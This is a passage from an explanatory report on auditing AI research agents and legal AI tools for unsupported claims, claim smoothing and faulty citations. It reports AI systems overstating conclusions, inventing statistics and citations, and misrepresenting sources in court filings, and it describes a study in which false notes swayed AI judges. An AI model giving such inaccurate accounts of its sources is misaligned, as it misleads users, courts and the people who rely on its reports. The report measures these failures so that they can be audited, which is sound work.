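| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page supports the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% failure rate. Claims labelled "vague" count as supported, though at least one of the study's examples of them looks like overreach. An overview stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and said the show usually lasts about three and a half hours. The inference is sensible, but the overview presented an estimate as a schedule. "Longer sleep improves concentration" could likewise be labelled "vague" or "omitted", depending on how strictly the model reads it.

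Other features of the study push the failure rate up. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media and video pages, although overviews often cite them. If those pages supported every failed claim they could have supported, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms because the cited pages had changed by the time the software saved them. As a result, fewer than half the claims in the climate category passed.

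Two annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. However, they worked from the passages the model had matched to each claim, so this check probably wouldn't reveal evidence the model had missed elsewhere.

### Sound claims with the wrong citation

A claim can look like overreach because the report cites the wrong source for it. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, separate this fault from unsupported claims by testing every statement against every source the system lists. They record the results in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation grid *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support grid *S*, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement. With the grids multiplied cell by cell and Σ standing for the sum of all cells:

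citation accuracy = Σ(*C* × *S*) ÷ Σ*C*

citation thoroughness = Σ(*C* × *S*) ÷ Σ*S*

In the paper's worked example, a report makes seven citations, and four of them point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid shows ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the report cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Two of the three inaccurate citations are attached to a statement that none of the listed sources supports, so that statement needs to be rewritten or removed. The third is attached to a statement that a different listed source supports, so that statement only needs a new citation.

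The researchers collected public AI products' answers to 303 questions in August 2025, and the products have all changed since. Among the deep research agents, GPT-5 had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1%. Gemini had the lowest, reported as 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text. For 12.5% of GPT-5's relevant statements, none of the listed sources offered support.

The same measure came to 97.5% for Perplexity, which is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0%. Its reports averaged about six citations, so three or four per report were accurate. For both figures to be right, nearly all of those accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge classed as irrelevant to the question. The judge's verdicts on support correlated only 0.62 with human verdicts in a sample of 100, so differences of a few points between products mean little.

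In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where errors enter a report. Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each an AI model with its own task. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Content and citations can change at every handover. The study examined three open-source systems (AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research questions.

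Their method compares a sentence with the material that the agent received, in this order:

1. A judging model extracts every passage in the agent's input that bears on the sentence. If these passages don't fully support it, the error is a "hallucination".
2. The method sets aside passages that arrived without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
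3. If the sentence carries no citation, the error is an uncited output.
4. If the sentence's own citations cover only part of the evidence it needs, the citations are insufficient.

If an agent passes all four checks, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the passages. In a test on 50 sentences, the method's labels matched those of human annotators in 76% of cases.

Insufficient citations can look like overreach to someone who sees only the finished report. Suppose a sentence draws on a survey and an experiment but cites only the survey. The survey alone can't support the sentence, so an outside auditor would conclude that the writer exaggerated. Hirsch and colleagues can recognise the missing citation because they have access to the agent's inputs. They classify claims that do go beyond the evidence as "hallucination", along with complete inventions.

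Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. These figures are upper limits on the share of errors in which the agents exaggerated, because they also include invented content. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, the researchers repeatedly found made-up statistics attached to real sources. Most errors in the other two systems involved missing or incomplete citations.

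Agents that summarised one document at a time made fewer mistakes than agents that summarised several together. The error rate for single-document summaries was 0.9% in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, where searchers summarised several documents together, 62.0% of sentences contained mistakes. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference, but the step of combining sources is worth auditing.

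The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, even though its error rate, 30.9%, was less than half that of the researcher agents. Many of the researchers' errors never reached the final report. When Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of questions. Replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the web pages had almost the same effect. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the true gains could be considerably smaller or larger.

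Even a citation to the right document can point to the wrong place in it. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had models answer 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages and draw a box around the passage, table or image that contained the evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but only 59.0 when the evidence also had to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell less, from 86.1 to 76.0. Imprecisely drawn boxes caused at most 5% of the failures, so in most location errors the model had chosen the wrong page or the wrong element.

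The gap between those scores isn't the share of correct answers with bad evidence, because the answer score is an average of graded marks and the combined score is a pass rate. A later study, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), directly calculates the fraction of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence. Both studies measure location errors, which an auditor should record separately from overreach. Otherwise, a reader who finds only a cautious sentence at the marked spot may conclude that the answer exaggerates a finding, even though the document states it plainly on another page.

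### Why the failure rates differ

The studies use the word "unsupported" for failures of quite different tests.

| Study | What it counts | Evidence it accepts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Individual facts | Any page cited in the answer | 11.0% |
| Jeong | Real citations | Usually the cited paper's title and abstract; partial support passes | 10.6% or 15.9%, depending on the judge |
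| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations by deep research agents | The cited page | 21–50% (60% with the lower Gemini figure) |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences paired with links, frontier models | The linked page | 23–61% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | All sources cited for the sentence; uncited sentences fail | 41–93% |

The four-sentence answer about sleep contains one overreaching sentence, but its failure rate ranges from 20% to 100% depending on the counting rule. By ALCE's recall, one sentence in four fails, or 25%. If the auditor tests each sentence against each of its links separately, the source on mood fails, and so do both timetables, because each covers only half of its sentence. Four of the six pairs then fail, or 67%. If the auditor splits the timetable sentence in two and accepts evidence from any cited page, one claim in five fails,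 or 20%. If one bad claim is enough to fail a response, the rate is 100%.

Leniency towards partial support matters about as much. The lowest rates come from Jeong and from Xu and colleagues, who both let partial or vague support pass. Hirsch and colleagues fail any sentence with incomplete support and also penalise missing citations, which the other studies in the table either excuse or don't count. Comparing two published rates therefore requires knowing how each study scores partially supported sentences.

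Some of the difference comes from what the systems were asked to write. Sport accounted for more than a third of the Google overviews, and a page either gives the score of a match or it doesn't. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found a similar pattern when they gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about details in that day's news. More than 70% of the errors came from chatbots finding the wrong source or no relevant one. Chatbots that found the right article usually picked the right answer. Questions about a date or a place leave little room for exaggeration, so doing well on them is weak evidence that a system would describe a clinical trial accurately.

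## Scoring conclusions drawn from many sources

An AI system can describe each of its sources accurately and still draw a conclusion that they don't justify. Suppose five universities test the idea from the hypothetical sleep study by starting lectures later. Marks improve at universities A and B and stay the same at C and D. At E, they improve only among students who commute. A deep research agent describes all five trials correctly but then concludes that "starting lectures later improves students' marks" and cites the trials at A and B.

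An auditor who checks claim-citation pairs will probably pass this conclusion, because both cited trials found an improvement. Comparing the conclusion with every source in the report, as Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do, wouldn't help, because their method looks for sources that support a statement and ignores those that count against it.

For this reason, *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes two separate scores. Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Contradiction transparency is the share of the sources' contradictions that the report points out. Both citations in the example are sound, so provenance soundness is 100%. A and B each contradict both C and D, and the report points out none of these four contradictions, so contradiction transparency is 0%.

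Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this kind of error smoothing. A claim counts as smoothed if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence taken together.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

The lecture conclusion meets all three conditions. The second condition separates smoothing from invented content. The evidence consists only of documents that the report cites, so this definition would not cover the fault if the agent had left C, D and E out of its report altogether. Greenberg calls that fault citation bias.

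### Following one claim through SmoothScore

Singha Roy and colleagues built a five-step procedure, SmoothScore, to measure how far a report's conclusions go beyond its source documents. They illustrate it with a report on whether reinforcement learning will become the main way to improve AI models' reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs. With "verifiable rewards", a program sets the reward by checking the model's answer, for instance to a maths problem.

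A small model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps their hedges and conditions. One conclusion in this report is that reinforcement learning, especially with verifiable rewards, "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training".

The instructions for this step also require the model to remove phrases such as "studies show" and "X's experiments found that". Removing them could accidentally strengthen a claim. For example, "Trial A found that later lectures improved marks" would become "later lectures improved marks", which no longer sounds like one result among several.

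**Collecting evidence for and against.** A support agent reads every cited document and copies out passages that back the claim. It found 61, including a report that one model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. A skeptic agent reads the same documents for passages that contradict or limit the claim. It found 77, including one about a strong reasoning model trained without reinforcement learning on only 1,000 examples. It also collects passages that confirm a limit the claim already admits or that report success with a rival method, so some of the 77 may not be objections.

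**Grouping by aspect.** The same small model lists the topics in each document that bear on the claim and merges the lists (step three), then files every passage under one topic (step four). The main topics here, which the researchers call aspects, were how well the method works and on which tasks, how reliable the checking programs are, and how practical the training is. The heading "large gains on tasks with objective checks" had 31 supporting passages and 9 countervailing ones, and was the only heading under which most passages were supporting.

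A larger model, GPT-5, reads the claim with its grouped evidence and scores the claim by the smallest repair it needs.

| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty, comparison or cause, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

GPT-5 gave the claim about reinforcement learning a 2, judging that it largely held but needed a caveat because the method depends on a reliable way to check answers. The 77-to-61 split in passages did not determine the score, since the judge may not infer anything from the number of passages on each side under the rubric. A lenient reader might have given the claim a 1, because "a mainstream component" allows for other methods.

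Another claim scored 4. GPT Luna 5.6 wrote in a report that generating images piece by piece, much as language models generate text, "appears more promising" than diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it. One cited paper, on a piece-by-piece model called Emu3, supports this because Emu3 beat a diffusion model in a human evaluation. An auditor looking only for support would have stopped there. But in a table in the same paper, the diffusion model has the higher score on an automatic test. Other cited studies found that diffusion models, or hybrids of the two methods, needed less computing power.

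### Results for seven systems

The researchers scored 5,674 conclusions from reports on 125 questions that each required combining many documents. The questions came from four benchmarks (ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics). The GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents. The percentages below combine the four benchmarks, with the lowest and highest result for a single benchmark in brackets. The last two columns are for ResearcherBench, the largest benchmark.

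| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Median words per report | Documents per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 26% (25–27%) | 2% | 1,710 | 10 |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28% (23–32%) | 3% | 1,828 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% (45–54%) | 4% | 1,328 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% (46–60%) | 6% | 2,125 | 22 |
| QUEST | 61% (55–73%) | 16% | 1,332 | 10 |
| DR Tulu | 63% (59–68%) | 9% | 1,948 | 17 |
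| Gemini Deep Research | 91% (85–93%) | 33% | 4,860 | 39 |

Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions so much that adding a caveat would not be enough to correct them. These rates are not comparable with the failure rates for individual citations, because they cover only six or seven conclusions per report and leave out most of the sentences.

Gemini's rate is more than three times that of Sol or Luna. Its reports are also much longer, but length doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Opus wrote shorter reports than Luna but had nearly twice its rate. Among reports by the same system, the rank correlation between length and score was only 0.12. The correlation was positive for all seven systems but too weak to be statistically reliable for any one of them. These results give little reason to expect that asking Gemini for a shorter report would bring its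 rate down to Sol's.

The number of documents could also matter because the skeptic agent reads every cited document, so a report citing 39 gives it more chances to find an objection than one citing 9. If this drove the scores, a system's reports with more documents should score worse than its reports with fewer. Overall they hardly do (correlation 0.03), although Sol's reports show a modest effect in this direction (0.27) and DR Tulu's show the reverse.

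The wording of the reports probably explains more. One Gemini report on attacks that feed false satellite positions to self-driving cars concluded that combining several sensors "ensures" a fake signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". The cited evidence shows that combining sensors often detects or limits such attacks but can also fail.

The user's question can also encourage smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more of it when users asked for an overview of a topic or asked which of two approaches was more promising, which presupposes a winner. An auditor comparing two systems should therefore ask both the same questions.

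### How claims become too strong

The researchers describe three recurring patterns. The first, unsupported composition, joins sound findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report named three techniques for making large AI models more efficient and claimed that together they ensure that even the largest models stay fast. Each technique can improve efficiency in some settings, but none of the cited documents reports a test of all three together, and each technique adds overhead that could cancel part of the gain. The claim scored 3. An auditor who checked each technique only against its own source would have missed the problem, because the three individual statements are true.

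Scope expansion drops the conditions under which a result holds, as when a finding about "80 first-year students" becomes a claim about "students". The same error occurs in conclusions drawn from many sources. One report claimed that models based on self-attention, a method for relating different parts of an input, need "substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that they perform poorly on new ones. The evidence was that some image models of this type had performed well with less training in particular comparisons. Many such models are as large as their rivals or larger, and they can overfit more when training data is scarce. The claim scored 4.

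Premature closure means presenting an open problem as solved. One report discussed a way for institutions such as hospitals to train a shared model without pooling their records. It claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the cited documents, the method reduces both problems, but accuracy still falls as the data differ more, and attacks on privacy remain possible. The judge gave the report's claim a 5.

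The patterns overlap. The claim about cheaper models also contains the word "ensures", which makes it as much a case of premature closure as of composition. The researchers offer the patterns as observations and don't count how often each occurs, so the headline rates can't be broken down by pattern.

### How often people agree with the judge

Two of the paper's authors independently scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 matched the first annotator's score 56% of the time and came within one point of it 93% of the time. This agreement is respectable for a subjective question on a five-point scale, but both annotators had helped develop the measure, and outsiders might agree less.

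The headline rates depend on the boundary between scores of 2 and 3. The first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more. At that rate, the annotator would have judged that nearly four in ten flagged conclusions needed at most a caveat.

Multiplying each headline rate by 0.62 gives the share of claims that both GPT-5 and the annotator would flag. This share leaves out claims that GPT-5 passed but the annotator would have flagged, and the paper doesn't report how common those were. The last column below assumes, purely for illustration, that the annotator would have flagged one in ten of the claims GPT-5 passed.

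| System | Flagged by GPT-5 | Confirmed at 62% | With one in ten passed claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 26% | 16% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 31% | 36% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 91% | 57% | 57% |

Gemini's rate falls the most because GPT-5 flagged nearly all its claims. The adjustment is crude because it uses one confirmation rate for every system, and a system with many 4s and 5s probably has more of its flags confirmed. The 62% confirmation rate is also uncertain. If GPT-5 flagged about 35 of the 73 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 78%. The evidence reasonably supports the conclusions that smoothing is common and that Gemini's reports contain more of it than Sol's. It gives weaker support to the claim that more than nine in ten of Gemini's conclusions are materially overstated.

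Average scores also suggest that GPT-5 exaggerates the differences between systems. The 73 claims came from three of them.

| Scorer | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research | Gap between Luna and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 | 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 | 1.54 |

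Models from Google and Anthropic ranked the three systems in the same order as GPT-5, as did the annotator. This suggests that the order doesn't result from GPT-5 favouring Luna and Sol, which come from the same company as it does. The absolute scores, however, depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna's claims nearly the same average score as GPT-5 gave Gemini's, so every headline rate would probably have been much higher with Claude as the judge. A SmoothScore is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same judge.

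Agreement on the final score is also weak evidence that the earlier steps worked. The annotators used the judge's rubric, which requires the scorer to treat the collected passages as the only evidence. If the support agent misses a crucial passage, a person and a model following that rubric will make the same mistake.

To test the collected passages separately, the researchers gave them to Luna and Sonnet 5 and asked for revised reports. Scores on an expert-written checklist rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points out of 100, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when the models revised without new material. The passages evidently contain information that experts want in a report. However, the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which makes it easier to cover more of a checklist. The test also doesn't show whether the passages give a balanced view of a claim.

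### Whether looking for objections biases the score

A reader who searches hard enough can find a qualification to almost any general statement. The skeptic agent searches for such qualifications, and the paper reports no run without it, so its effect on the rates is unknown.

Research on AI judges gives some idea of the risk. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether the methods in 1,099 research proposals were sound. With a neutral prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals. A prompt that told them to reject anything not clearly strong mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections. The models then approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but the share of good proposals they recognised fell from 91.8% to 36.2%.

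SmoothScore is less exposed to this because the skeptic agent doesn't give the verdict. Its instructions state that finding nothing against a claim is a common and correct outcome, and a second agent argues the other side. The judge also gave 36% to 59% of Luna's and Sol's conclusions a score of 1, depending on the dataset, so the search for objections doesn't lead it to fault every conclusion.

The skeptic agent could still influence the judge through the way it presents its evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether another AI had completed a task. They added a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, false notes that a task had failed did more damage than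 false notes that it had succeeded. A note that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless note of the same length.

SmoothScore's judge may see a label showing which agent found a passage. The label contains no statement about the claim, so on this evidence it should do little harm. The short notes attached to the passages are a greater concern, because each explains how the passage relates to the claim. Under the rubric, the judge should rely on the quotation instead of the note, but Brown and colleagues found simple countermeasures reduced the bias without removing it. The comparison is imperfect, since their notes were deliberately false and the skeptic agent's notes may well be correct.

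A test with no skeptic agent suggests that smoothing is real. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose experts combine the results of medical studies. They gave 24 models the studies behind each review and asked whether a treatment led to a higher, lower or unchanged outcome, whether its effect was uncertain, or whether there was too little data. The models did worst when the experts had answered "uncertain", and often chose a definite answer instead. The models are now old, and the best matched the experts on only 62% of questions, so some of these errors probably came from misreading the studies.

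An auditor could also use the same reviews as a control for SmoothScore, by running the full procedure on the conclusions Cochrane's experts wrote and the studies they relied on. If many of those conclusions scored 3 or more, either the experts smooth too or the procedure raises false alarms, and a second group of experts could decide which. Running the procedure again without the skeptic agent would show how much that agent adds.

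### Counting contradictions with ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure a narrower problem with a simpler procedure. They split an answer into small claims and label each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it. Write *D*⁺ for the number of supporting documents and *D*⁻ for the number of contradicting ones. The procedure gives two scores:

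- CS-C is the share of claims for which *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ are both above zero.
- CS-R is the average over all claims of *D*⁻ ÷ (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻).

Lower is better for both. Trials A and B support the claim "starting lectures later improves students' marks", E supports it in part, and C and D contradict it. The claim therefore counts as conflicted, and its ratio is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If the agent had written "later lectures improved marks in some trials but not in others", every trial would support at least part of the sentence and the ratio would be 0.

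The rule about partial support favors balanced sentences, but it also hides missing conditions. Suppose all five trials had resembled E, with better marks only among commuters. Each would partly support the claim that later lectures improve marks, so the claim's ratio would be 0, even though it omits a limit found in every trial. ConflictScore can therefore miss scope expansion and unsupported composition, which can occur without any contradiction in the documents. SmoothScore's judge is meant to detect both.

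ConflictScore can also penalise a fair report. Liu and colleagues suspect that it splits a passage such as "A found an improvement; C found none" into two claims, each contradicted by another document. SmoothScore reduces this risk by extracting a conclusion together with its counterpart. ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight, whether it is a clinical trial or a conspiracy website.

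A person can quickly check each label the procedure produces because it answers a small question, whereas a SmoothScore can rest on one judgment about more than a hundred passages. In a test on 2,293 examples, the procedure was right 93% of the time about whether a claim's documents conflicted. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the test data. But more than half the examples come from datasets with planted falsehoods, such as a passage naming Joe Biden as the author of Barack Obama's memoir. Disagreements between studies are usually harder to spot, because two trials can reach different results by testing different people.

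## Checking whether legal citations support the argument

Unlike most scientific writing, legal writing has formal rules for stating how strongly a source supports a claim. These rules let an auditor compare the stated strength with the source, and often go straight to the relevant page. But lawyers also argue by applying old decisions to new facts, which makes it harder to determine what a decision supports.

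### What a legal citation asserts

A legal citation offers an authority, usually an earlier court decision, in support of a proposition. American lawyers mostly follow a manual called *The Bluebook*. It puts the names of the parties first, as in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, and then the details that locate the decision:

217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)

The citation first gives the volume (217), the series of published opinions (F.R.D.) and the page where the decision begins (309). The next number, 322, is the pinpoint citation, the page where the lawyer claims the support appears. The court and year follow in brackets.

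Pinpoint citations, which give a specific page, matter because an opinion can run to dozens of pages. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes an Ohio court that warned a lawyer it would disregard case citations that lacked page numbers. But in the documents studied in *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), only 36% of the case citations in court opinions and 23% of those in lawyers' briefs were pinpoint citations.

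A legal citation may begin with a signal, a word or phrase that shows how the source relates to the proposition. No signal means that the source states the proposition directly. "See" means that the source clearly supports the proposition, but the reader must infer it. "Cf." means that the source addresses a different point that supports the proposition by analogy, and "but see" introduces a source that contradicts the proposition.

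In an invented case, *Reed v. Northern University*, a court ruled that a public university must tell students what they are accused of before expelling them.

| Sentence | Citation | What the lawyer asserts about *Reed* | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A public university must tell students the charge before expelling them." | *Reed* | The court stated this rule | Yes |
| "A public university must tell students the charge before suspending them." | *Reed* | The court stated this rule | No, it ruled only on expulsion |
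| The same sentence about suspension | *See Reed* | The rule clearly follows from the decision | Open to argument |
| The same sentence about suspension | *Cf. Reed* | The court decided a different point that supports the rule by analogy | Yes |

An AI system that copies the sentence about suspension but drops the "cf." therefore overstates the source's support, even though the sentence itself is unchanged. An auditor has to extract the signal with the claim and grade them together. A checker that looks only for support will also flag every correct "but see" citation, because that signal introduces a source that contradicts the claim.

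### Real decisions misreported in court

In the best-known case of fabrication, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. A search of a case database would have shown that the citations were fake.

Such filings have become more common since. Liu and colleagues combined their own list with legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of AI errors in court filings, and counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. They also tested eight successive versions of free ChatGPT on 92 drafting tasks modelled on those filings. The share of citations that were invented or paired with the wrong case name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These percentages don't include real cases cited for something they don't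 support.

Charlotin's database also contains filings that misreport real decisions. In an example reproduced by Verma, a filing cited *Zubulake* correctly but attributed to it the words "The duty to supervise is nondelegable". This is invented content because the opinion doesn't contain those words, although they resemble principles discussed in the *Zubulake* decisions. If the lawyer had paraphrased the principle without quotation marks, the error might have been only overreach.

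A ruling that comes closer to overreach is the Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. John C. Farris* (2026), decided by a federal appeals court in April 2026. Farris's lawyer had filed briefs prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The cases in the briefs were real, but the briefs misquoted them and misstated what they decided. Extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describe two of the errors. Both concern a rule that increases the sentence of someone who led a crime:

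- The main brief claimed that the court had reversed such an increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.
- In *United States v. Anthony* the court really had set an increase aside, but only over a question of counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal.

A reader who checks the outcome will catch the error about *Washington*. The court in *Anthony* ruled the way the lawyer needed, so the reader has to check the court's reasoning.

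The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to be competent and candid with the court, and Verma interprets them as a duty to verify before filing. The judges in *Farris* said explicitly that this duty covers propositions as well as citations, whatever tools a lawyer uses, and that citing real authorities "does not absolve" a lawyer who misreports them. They removed the lawyer from the appeal and denied him payment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

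The two kinds of error often occur together. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another 2026 ruling by the same court. Two lawyers had cited more than 24 fakes, along with sources that didn't contain the quoted words or didn't support the proposition. An auditor who finds one fabricated case in a filing should therefore read the real ones too.

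### Commercial research tools in 2024

Legal publishers sell research tools that search the publishers' databases before answering, and some have advertised the results as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions in the first half of 2024. It assessed whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether it was grounded. A correct answer is "misgrounded" if it cites a source for a key statement but misinterprets the source or uses one that doesn't apply. The paper's example is an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

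Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. The hallucination rate was between 17% and 33%, depending on the tool. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated in a third of its answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which is usually a safer failure than a false citation.

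These figures combine overreach with plain errors, and overreach can fall into either category. An answer that cites *Reed* for a rule about suspensions would count as incorrect if no such rule exists, and as misgrounded if the rule exists but comes from another case. The 17–33% can therefore serve only as an upper limit on the share of answers that contained overreach.

The definition is also stricter than the one used for most research reports, because a citation has to reflect current law. Lexis+ AI gave an outdated test for abortion laws and linked to a real decision that was still in force. That decision described the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. A checker that only compared the answer with the linked decision might well have passed the answer.

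LLRX points out that the test predates both CoCounsel's August 2025 release and Lexis's Protégé, and that both publishers disputed the findings. *Farris* is evidence that a later product can still contribute to a misleading brief, but one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

### Changing the case or only the page

Verma's study, from August 2026, asks whether models can detect a legal citation that doesn't support its proposition. It uses about 2,000 citations from federal court opinions and several hundred from briefs, and leaves out those that only recount a case's history or offer background or contrast. Verma treated the original citations as sound and made faulty ones by altering them in three ways:

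- **Different case:** a case from an unrelated document replaces the original.
- **Neighbouring case:** another case cited earlier in the same document replaces it, so the subject is usually similar. This was possible only for court opinions.
- **Wrong page:** the case stays the same and only the pinpoint page changes.

A model receives the paragraph, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited authority. If the citation names a page, the model sees only that page. It then answers yes or no to whether the text supports the proposition and gives a reason. In the wrong-page test, the model therefore sees only the page that doesn't support the proposition and doesn't have to search a long opinion.

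Three legal analysts with litigation experience checked whether the altered citations were unsound. Each labelled 23 citations from opinions and 23 from briefs without seeing the expected answers. On average, they matched the expected answer 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, though one analyst matched only 70% for briefs. Ten citations in each set were labelled by all three analysts, who all agreed on nine from opinions and eight from briefs.

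This is reasonable support for the method, but the sample is small. Some altered citations may still be sound by chance, for instance if a court repeats its rule on a second page. If that were true of 12% of them, a perfect checker would score only 88%.

Verma tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows the results for court opinions, starting with the model that flagged sound citations least often. The last two columns show the results with a stricter prompt.

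| Model | Different case caught | Neighbouring case caught | Wrong page caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong page caught, strict prompt | Sound citations flagged, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.2% | 74.6% | 43.6% | 9.8% | 63.4% | 16.4% |
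| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 73.6% | 38.4% | 11.2% | 66.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 83.2% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 11.9% | 72.9% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.2% | 88.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 57.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
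| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 66.3% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.8% | 76.3% | 42.0% | 20.0% | 58.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9% | 84.8% | 59.5% | 43.7% | 82.6% | 64.2% |

The models caught 93–100% of the citations to a different case across opinions and briefs, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did worse than GPT-5. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's detection rate by 11 points and slightly lowered its false positive rate, but the model still missed 40% of the wrong pages.

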